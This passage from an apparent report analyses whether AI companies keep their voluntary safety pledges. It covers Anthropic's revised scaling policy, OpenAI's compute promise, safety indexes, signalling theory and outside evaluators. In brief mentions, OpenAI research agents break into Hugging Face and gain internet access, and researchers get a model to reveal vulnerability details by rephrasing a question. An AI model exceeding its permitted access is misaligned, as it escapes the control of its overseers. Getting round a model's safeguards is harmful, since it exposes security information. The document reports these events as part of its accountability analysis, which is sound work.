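These reasons rested on the company's familiar argument about rivals. It wrote that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Williams and Freund reported a further reason. The old rules gave a company an incentive not to admit that its model had crossed a threshold, because it would then face large costs or even a pause.

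In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. But he accepted that it had been easy to read the old version as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

Most of the critics didn't ask Anthropic to return to the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought that abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise, but argued that it had still broken its word. Many people worried about AI had treated the policy as a compromise that let Anthropic keep building for now because it would stop if it couldn't do so safely. Some had decided whether to support the company, or even where to work, partly because of such assurances. Anthropic had benefited from their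 goodwill for more than two years and could not return that benefit. Mowshowitz also saw a pattern. Before the scaling policy existed, many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and by 2026 it was plainly doing so.

A further objection is that Anthropic knew before 2026 that a careless rival might drag everyone down. In a 2023 footnote to the first version, the company named this risk and promised not to use it as an excuse. Its best reply is that it had expected governments to step in by now. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

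### Weakened or broken?

Under the definitions above, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. It followed its own procedure, published the new text and explained it. As far as is known, no model had required a pause under the old text by then. Mowshowitz is right that people relied on more than the text, but they were relying partly on an impression. Anthropic can fairly be blamed for not correcting that impression, even though it didn't violate the rule.

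It is harder to judge whether the company had good reason. Anthropic revised the rule before it had to pause, but shortly before the old rule would have become very inconvenient. In November 2026, the company told investors that a dramatic acceleration might be imminent, and such an acceleration is close to the threshold that had required security against states. If the 2025 wording had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to achieve that security, pause, or use its footnote about rivals.

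Williams and Freund reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy at first, but they became more positive after studying it and found the company's reasons largely persuasive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. But they argued that a company which thinks only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did at the time. Later that year, Anthropic's leader called for a powerful federal agency and a coordinated slowdown, which partly answers this complaint.

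The revision looks weaker as protection against the danger itself. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. These give outsiders more information, including about models that the company uses only internally. But a report that a model is dangerous doesn't stop anyone from releasing it. Williams and Freund doubted that such a report would attract nearly as much scrutiny as a broken pledge. They also noted that the policy required outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

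Anthropic has since tightened some of the rules. In April 2026 it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. It also announced that it had met two of its safety goals, though one was to launch some ambitious security research projects and the other was to complete an internal report. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, but the company replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months, so outsiders who want to know what the company has promised need to check that they are reading the current version.

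### OpenAI's computing pledge

Some promises lapse without being revised. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The pledge was unusually concrete, and it committed a resource that is expensive and that other teams at an AI company also want.

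The wording of OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of the company's machines at any one time, or a total that OpenAI could spread over four years at 5% a year. The amount was also based on what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's resources as the company bought more. Almost nobody outside the company could have checked the figure under either reading.

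In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The promise covered four years, until July 2027, so the company could in theory claim it still has time. But if *Fortune*'s sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep the promise while the team existed and never announced a change that outsiders could challenge.

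The silence makes it harder to tell whether the leaders ever meant to hand over so much. Anthropic's critics can cite a series of dated documents, while OpenAI's have a press report and a few resignations.

### The clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

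A company that reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model doesn't break its promise by doing so, because it disclosed the exception beforehand. OpenAI's conditions for using its clause are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The reasoning also becomes dangerous when several companies adopt it. Suppose one developer releases a risky model and a second lowers its safeguards to slightly above the first one's level. A third can then cite both to justify lowering its own, and all three end up less careful than when they started without having broken a promise.

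A company has a decent argument for releasing a dangerous ability that a careless rival has already made available to anyone, since withholding it would prevent very little harm and lose customers to that rival. The argument is strongest when misuse is the main danger, but it is weak for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional uncontrollable model adds to the danger.

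### Google's late safety documentation

In 2023, Google promised the White House that whenever it released a significant new model, it would publish a report on the model's safety tests and limitations. It made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. But on 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the usual safety document.

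Google said the release was "experimental", but within days anyone could use the model free in the company's app. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little detail. Google added more later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

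Google had a reasonable point, because developers learn things from a limited trial that belong in a final report. But a release is much harder to call limited when the public can use the model. People also need safety information most at the start, when nobody outside the company knows what the model can do. Google published what it had promised, but late, and defended the delay with a definition that few users would have guessed.

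### Attempts to score the companies

Individual cases can mislead, since critics collect the worst ones. Several groups have each tried to score many companies by a single set of rules, but the groups measured quite different things.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. Sixteen companies had signed the eight commitments that included Google's reporting promise. The researchers broke these into 30 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who find flaws in its systems. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

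The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. This commitment had only three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 points available across all 16.

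The other 11 may still have protected their weights. A company has good reason not to publish how it guards something valuable, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. A zero means that outsiders can't confirm that a company kept its promise. That is a real weakness in a voluntary promise with no inspector, but the number of zeros is a poor estimate of how many companies broke their word.

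The yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how much a company did. One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research. A company could earn that point with a few good papers, whether it gave its safety team 20% of its computing power or 1%.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and then weighted the scores by importance.

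Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores look very low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard from industries with decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. That is a fairer target, since at least one competitor has already accepted each of those commitments.

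The study graded Anthropic's 2025 policy, so it doesn't reflect the revision. Under its grading rules, replacing a firm promise to pause with a conditional one should lower the score for that part, even if the company's practices stay the same. A company could also raise its score by promising a great deal and doing none of it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its framework, after releasing a model whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Releasing Grok 4 without a model card broke a promise, but removing the thresholds at most weakened one, since they had appeared only in a draft.

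### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines promises, conduct and research in a single grade. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators, from whistleblowing rules to military use, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades.

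Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. METR's December 2025 count of frameworks with conditions for halting development therefore probably overstates the promises in force by the following summer.

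Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, four months after removing its best-known promise. The grade may be justified, because the framework has many other parts and most competitors' frameworks are less substantial. But a reader who saw only the grade wouldn't know that Anthropic had recently weakened its framework on the point its critics cared about most.

The institute itself campaigns for a pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the panel included prominent researchers, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who share its concerns. Reviewers who think nobody should be building superintelligence now are unlikely to give high marks to a plan for building it carefully, and no company got better than a D+ for its strategy against existential risk. The reviewers are experts, and someone less worried might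 be too lenient. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one or two strict reviewers pulled an average down.

Rankings also change with the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta had made more explicit commitments in writing. The institute, which also counted research and conduct, put Google DeepMind well ahead. All three projects put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, but both companies publish a lot about safety, which raises their scores in all three.

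None of the projects could inspect a company from the inside, and a company may do more or less than it promised in writing. The index listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause, but OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Mistral objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, which other companies can fit with whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection about open models has some force, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of its models, and a company that gives its weights away can hardly do that. Other indicators, such as monitoring for misuse, suit companies that run their models on their own computers.

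But openness can't explain most of Mistral's grade. Meta has also released open models and came fourth. Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire. A company can also protect whistleblowers or explain who is responsible for safety whether or not it publishes its weights. Mistral had promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues listed it among six companies that had not kept that promise, and in July 2026 the institute was still urging it to publish one.

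## How outsiders can tell a binding promise from a cheap one

Scores and indexes mostly reward a company for what it has published, and a careless company can publish a good promise as easily as a careful company can. Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring since the 1970s. Every job applicant claims to be good, so an employer looks for something a bad applicant would find too hard to imitate.

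### Spence's theory of signalling

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained the idea with a small model. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which are which. Anyone can get more education, but each unit costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After the cost of studying, a weaker applicant who meets the requirement is left with 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get with no education, while a stronger applicant is left with 1.25. Only the stronger applicants study, so the employer is right to pay educated people more, even though education in this model teaches them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect, whereas everybody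 would study to meet a lower one and nobody would study to meet a higher one.

This works only because studying is a greater burden for one group than for the other. If the burden were equal, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however heavy the burden was. Similarly, outsiders have good reason to believe an AI company's safety promise if a sincere company would lose less by making it than it would gain from being believed, while an insincere company would lose more than it would gain.

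The main risk for an insincere company is getting caught. Suppose a company gains 10 from being believed about safety and loses 30 if it is exposed for breaking its promise. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss is 6. An insincere company still gains 4 on average, so it makes the same promise as a sincere one, and outsiders can't tell them apart. It stops promising only when the chance of exposure exceeds one third, because the expected loss is then more than 10.

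A sincere company also faces costs, because it has to do what it promised and might break the promise by accident. If keeping the promise costs 4, exposure costs 30 and the chance of exposure for an accident is 5%, its expected cost is 5.5, and promising is still worthwhile. Outside checks that raise an insincere company's chance of exposure to 50% would raise its expected cost to 15 and deter it. A heavier penalty could also deter insincere companies, but too heavy a penalty would deter sincere ones as well. If exposure cost 300, the sincere company's 5% risk from an accident would by itself cost 15, and it would be better off promising nothing.

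An insincere company benefits when promises are easy to revise. Suppose it can sometimes see exposure coming and rewrite its promise first, much as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before having to act on it, and that it loses only 8 through embarrassment when it revises openly. If it manages this half the time, its average loss falls from 30 to 19, and it will keep making promises until the chance of trouble passes about 53%. If it can always revise in time, it never loses more than 8, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so outside checking won't deter it. If a coming share sale doubled the value of being believed to 20, the original threshold would rise from one third to two thirds.

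The theory assumes that a company knows whether it is sincere. Leaders who have deceived themselves expect to keep their promise, so they think they are unlikely to be caught breaking it and make it readily. The employer in Spence's model also finds out fairly soon how good each new worker is and can correct a mistaken belief, but people outside an AI company may wait years to learn whether it will keep a promise.

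Spence was writing about people who look for work only occasionally. He noted that people who send signals repeatedly have another reason to be accurate, because they can build a reputation for reliability. AI companies make promises all the time, so much of the 30 in the example would be lost trust in their later promises. But a leader who expects the race to superintelligence to be over in three years has less reason to care about that loss.

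### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this kind of thinking to AI. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. They describe four kinds, which also appear in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper on credibility:

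- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays from the start and can't get back, such as the cost of building a large testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, such as the continuing cost of accounting for how a data centre uses its AI chips.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them later. A company might spend more on developing a model whose workings people can understand, then save money because the model is easier to fix.

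These four kinds of costly signal differ in how well they separate sincere companies from insincere ones. Tying one's hands with a public promise is more convincing when a breach is likely to be exposed. A sunk cost doesn't restrain a company once it has been paid, and a testing facility costs the same whether or not managers listen to its staff. Instalments are more useful to outsiders, who can see when the company stops paying. Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company might expect to profit from them anyway.

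The report's last case study compared AI companies. Imbrie and colleagues criticised the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable, and classed the delay as an instalment cost. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave much the same account, saying the company had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between it and publicly available models was smaller.

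Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was probably a good signal at the time, since ChatGPT became a household name while Claude was unavailable. But it only showed how a small company behaved in 2022, and it didn't commit Anthropic to waiting again. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that it later abandoned that approach with Claude 3 Opus.

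### The report and OpenAI's board

When she co-wrote that comparison, Toner was on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI said the directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was also a way for OpenAI to bind itself.

A few weeks before the board used that power in November 2023, Sam Altman met Toner to complain about the report. Metz, Mickle and Isaac of the *New York Times* saw an email in which he told colleagues he had reprimanded her. He thought the report was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI.

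Altman's complaint was reasonable, because directors seldom praise a competitor at their own company's expense. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, agreed. Under oath in October 2025, he called the report "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and said he had at one point supported removing Toner, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. A lawyer for OpenAI also asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely about that association.

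Altman then spoke to other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues as supporting her removal, according to a *New Yorker* account summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

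The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, thought the report was a pretext for removing Toner. The six-member board had failed for months to agree on new members. Without Toner, Altman and his allies would have had a temporary majority and could have chosen directors who agreed with him. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing Altman's motive, and his email shows that he was also worried about the report itself.

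On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The report contributed to that decision but was hardly the main cause. Toner said in a 2024 interview that directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when he began lying to them about her, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She accused him of withholding information for years and said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also blamed a "pattern of behavior" in testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

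Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But he testified that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, another executive, and that he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to it. The firm also found that the board had described its reasons honestly and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's new leaders had an obvious interest in a reassuring account,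 but this one largely agrees with Toner's on the central point, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last against the opposition of the staff and the company's largest investor. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The episode only partly supports that claim, because the directors were not trying to stop an unsafe product. Nobody knows whether the staff would have backed Altman if the directors had been doing so.

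### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of a safety commitment because the company knew what the other side wanted and that refusing could be expensive. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

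Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates for the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept it. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

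The $200 million contract was worth less than a day's revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning by September. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that several defence contractors had begun moving to other AI providers. After the appeals ruling, lawyers writing in Law360 (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*) advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled.

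It is less clear how much of this the company knowingly accepted. Officials had threatened the designation in public before Anthropic refused. But the government had publicly used the procurement law behind it only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, so Amodei may have thought the threat was a bluff. Imbrie and colleagues warn that signals can be costly by accident. If Anthropic didn't expect the loss, it is weak evidence of what the company was willing to sacrifice.

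The refusal also benefited Anthropic by giving it a dramatic example of standing by a principle, which may appeal to private customers who worry about how their suppliers use AI. It probably also prevented resignations, and a wave of them could easily cost a company that depends on scarce researchers more than losing a Pentagon contract. But a company that cared only about money would have found it easier to accept the new wording and let the military decide what was lawful. Outsiders would have struggled to find out how soldiers used the model. Self-interest therefore explains the refusal less well than it explains most safety gestures.

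Outsiders should be careful about what they conclude from a costly refusal. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A company that loses a lot of money by refusing to build surveillance tools has shown that it cares about surveillance, but that is only indirect evidence of whether it would delay a profitable model because its tests had gone badly.

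The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A ruling in August found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But an appeals panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably reverse this ruling too, because it had reversed similar ones in three major cases since 2018.

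A final victory in court would reduce Anthropic's losses from the refusal, but the original decision would be just as informative, because the company had to make it in February, before it knew how any judge would rule.

### Powerful models that the public can't use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't plan to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. The company instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar models.

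Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling the model to everyone, but its partners could still use the model, the announcement drew attention to the model's abilities, and competitors had less opportunity to study it. A company can also use a restricted model for its own research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that by August Anthropic had another model, "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", that it intended only for internal use. If AI is speeding up the development of its successors, internal use may be the most valuable use, and a company can give up much less than it seems to by withholding a model from customers.

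Critics see the restriction as promotion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* argues that the dangerous model became the centrepiece of Anthropic's policy agenda and calls the company a lobbying firm with a technological branch. Outsiders can't easily settle this by checking the company's claims. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported for two later models, partly because they depended on internal testing methods. Glasswing's partners had access to the restricted model and could have contradicted a false claim about its hacking abilities, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented them outright, but the partners could not have checked why Anthropic restricted it.

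Calling a model dangerous can also backfire. In June Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg wrote that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and also a competitor, had reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. A purely promotional warning would be risky if it encouraged the government to shut the product down.

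Self-interest explains a restricted release about as well as caution does. A company would give stronger evidence of caution if it stopped using a dangerous model itself, or held one back after a rival had released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues admired Anthropic's delay of Claude, but Anthropic ended that delay once a rival had released a model first.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Three days after the September pause began, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally.

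Eleven days is a noticeable delay when competitors release new models every few weeks, and expensive computers may have stood idle. OpenAI accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals to stop, even though AI companies often say that slowing down alone is pointless. But it could probably make up part of the loss, since engineers can use the time to fix problems or give the computers other work.

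Self-interest explains the pause quite well. After the Hugging Face incident, a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. Even a company that did not care about humanity would want to know how its model had got online before switching it back on. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI could recognise and act on an urgent danger than that it would sacrifice much for safety.

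The changes that followed are more informative because they burden OpenAI for as long as they stay in place. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures may slow useful research. Outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's word that it is keeping the restrictions in place, and the company would be most tempted to relax them when a competitor pulled ahead.

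### Evaluators and the chance of exposure

Outside evaluators could make promises like these easier to believe by raising the chance that a broken promise is exposed. In the invented example, that chance had to exceed one third to deter an insincere company from promising. Exposure requires the evaluator to publish a breach as well as find it. Suppose an evaluator finds 80% of broken promises, but the company lets it publish only 40% of what it finds. The chance of exposure is then 32%, and an insincere company will still promise. If the evaluator could publish half its findings, the chance would be 40%, and the company would no longer make the promise.

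An evaluator's freedom to publish matters about as much as its skill, and that freedom depends on who pays it and who gives it access. Olson reported that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. The main suspicion is that everyone involved belongs to the same small community and will treat Anthropic as an ally. The funders' concern with existential risk is not obviously a reason to go easy on a company, since a funder who fears extinction might want an evaluator to be harsh.

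METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, attracts most of this suspicion. Sceptics told Olson that its ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Competitors can't check whether those ties affected a result, so METR's reports will persuade fewer people than their quality may deserve. Ties don't prove that an evaluator has softened a finding, and most people who know how to test frontier models have worked at or near the companies that build them. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about one man's communication with METR, the Associated Press reported.

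Elon Musk proposed that the leading companies, including several in China, test one another's models before release. A rival would have little reason to be lenient, but it would have good reason to exaggerate what it found and might learn valuable secrets. In the earlier dispute over Fable, Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but because it sells competing models, some analysts suspected it of wanting to hinder Anthropic.

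A permanent standards body could be more independent than a single evaluator or a rival. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal for a body modelled on FINRA and had begun before the alarm of September. If all the large companies paid for the body, none could easily punish it for a bad result, but they could still share an interest in lenient standards. Olson cited Meta's Oversight Board, which he called "largely toothless", as a warning about self-regulation in technology.

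Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wanted agreed methods for measuring safety, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed tests, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". Testing makes failures more likely to be exposed, and compulsory repairs increase the penalty for them. A body that can only publish reports relies on customers, investors or voters to impose a penalty.

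A law could provide the missing power. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators into their development process. OpenAI had opposed compulsory audits in several states, so its support is some evidence that it objected more to having many different systems than to audits themselves. But endorsing a bill commits a company to little if the bill is unlikely to pass, and the Trump administration was openly sceptical of the dangers this one addressed. A company that wanted to send a stronger signal could accept the bill's requirements now, under a contract that let the evaluator publish and that the company could not cancel after a bad result.

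## How internal safety disagreements become public and how companies respond

Safety staff at an AI company usually know before any outside evaluator when the company has strained or broken a promise, because they see the test results and know which requests for more time or computing power management refused. Outsiders mostly learn about these disagreements when an employee speaks publicly or a lawsuit reveals old emails, and by then both sides have a reason to describe events in their own favor.

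### How disagreements get out

People who resign can speak from direct knowledge, and more freely than they could as employees. But they still have to keep the company's secrets, so they tend to describe its culture rather than its decisions. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very powerful AI, left in May 2024, he first posted only "I resigned" and later wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders could not tell from that phrase which products he meant or which safety work had suffered.

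An open letter shows that a concern is more than one person's grudge, but its signers have to agree on the wording, which pushes them towards general statements. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and protect people who go public after other routes have failed. Stuart Russell, who endorsed the letter, called it "quite brave and effective" because it came from the inside, according to The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024). The letter described no particular incident, an omission Platformer raised in its headline, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024).

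Leaks are usually more specific. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that reached the *New York Times*. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the leak on 29 October, complaining that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter, on 31 August, hadn't mentioned the warnings. If the report is accurate, OpenAI knew about the objection but left it out of its answer to Congress. But the source of a leak chooses what to pass on, and outsiders don't know what else the executives said or did about the warning.

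Court exhibits can show what leaders wrote privately. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. The next month, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed colleagues that as they got closer to building AI it would be "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever was responding to a concern that open publication might help someone reckless build a dangerous system, so he had a safety reason for his view, but the company benefited from a public image that didn't reflect it. Parties to a lawsuit choose exhibits that help their case, though, and OpenAI released this one because it showed Musk agreeing.

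Prosecutors can also use what staff have said. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees warning of a "meaningful risk" that AI progress leads to an irreversible loss of control. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict oversight of its tests, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with material it had already published. OpenAI can answer these allegations in court, and the case could eventually bring out internal documents that no employee was free to release.

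Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify on 5 October 2026 alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Unlike someone who posts a statement online, a witness at a hearing has to answer questions, and legislators can put the same question to a critic and a company on the same day. Hearings work less well when the important facts are technical, since a council member may not know which follow-up question to ask.

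### How companies answer

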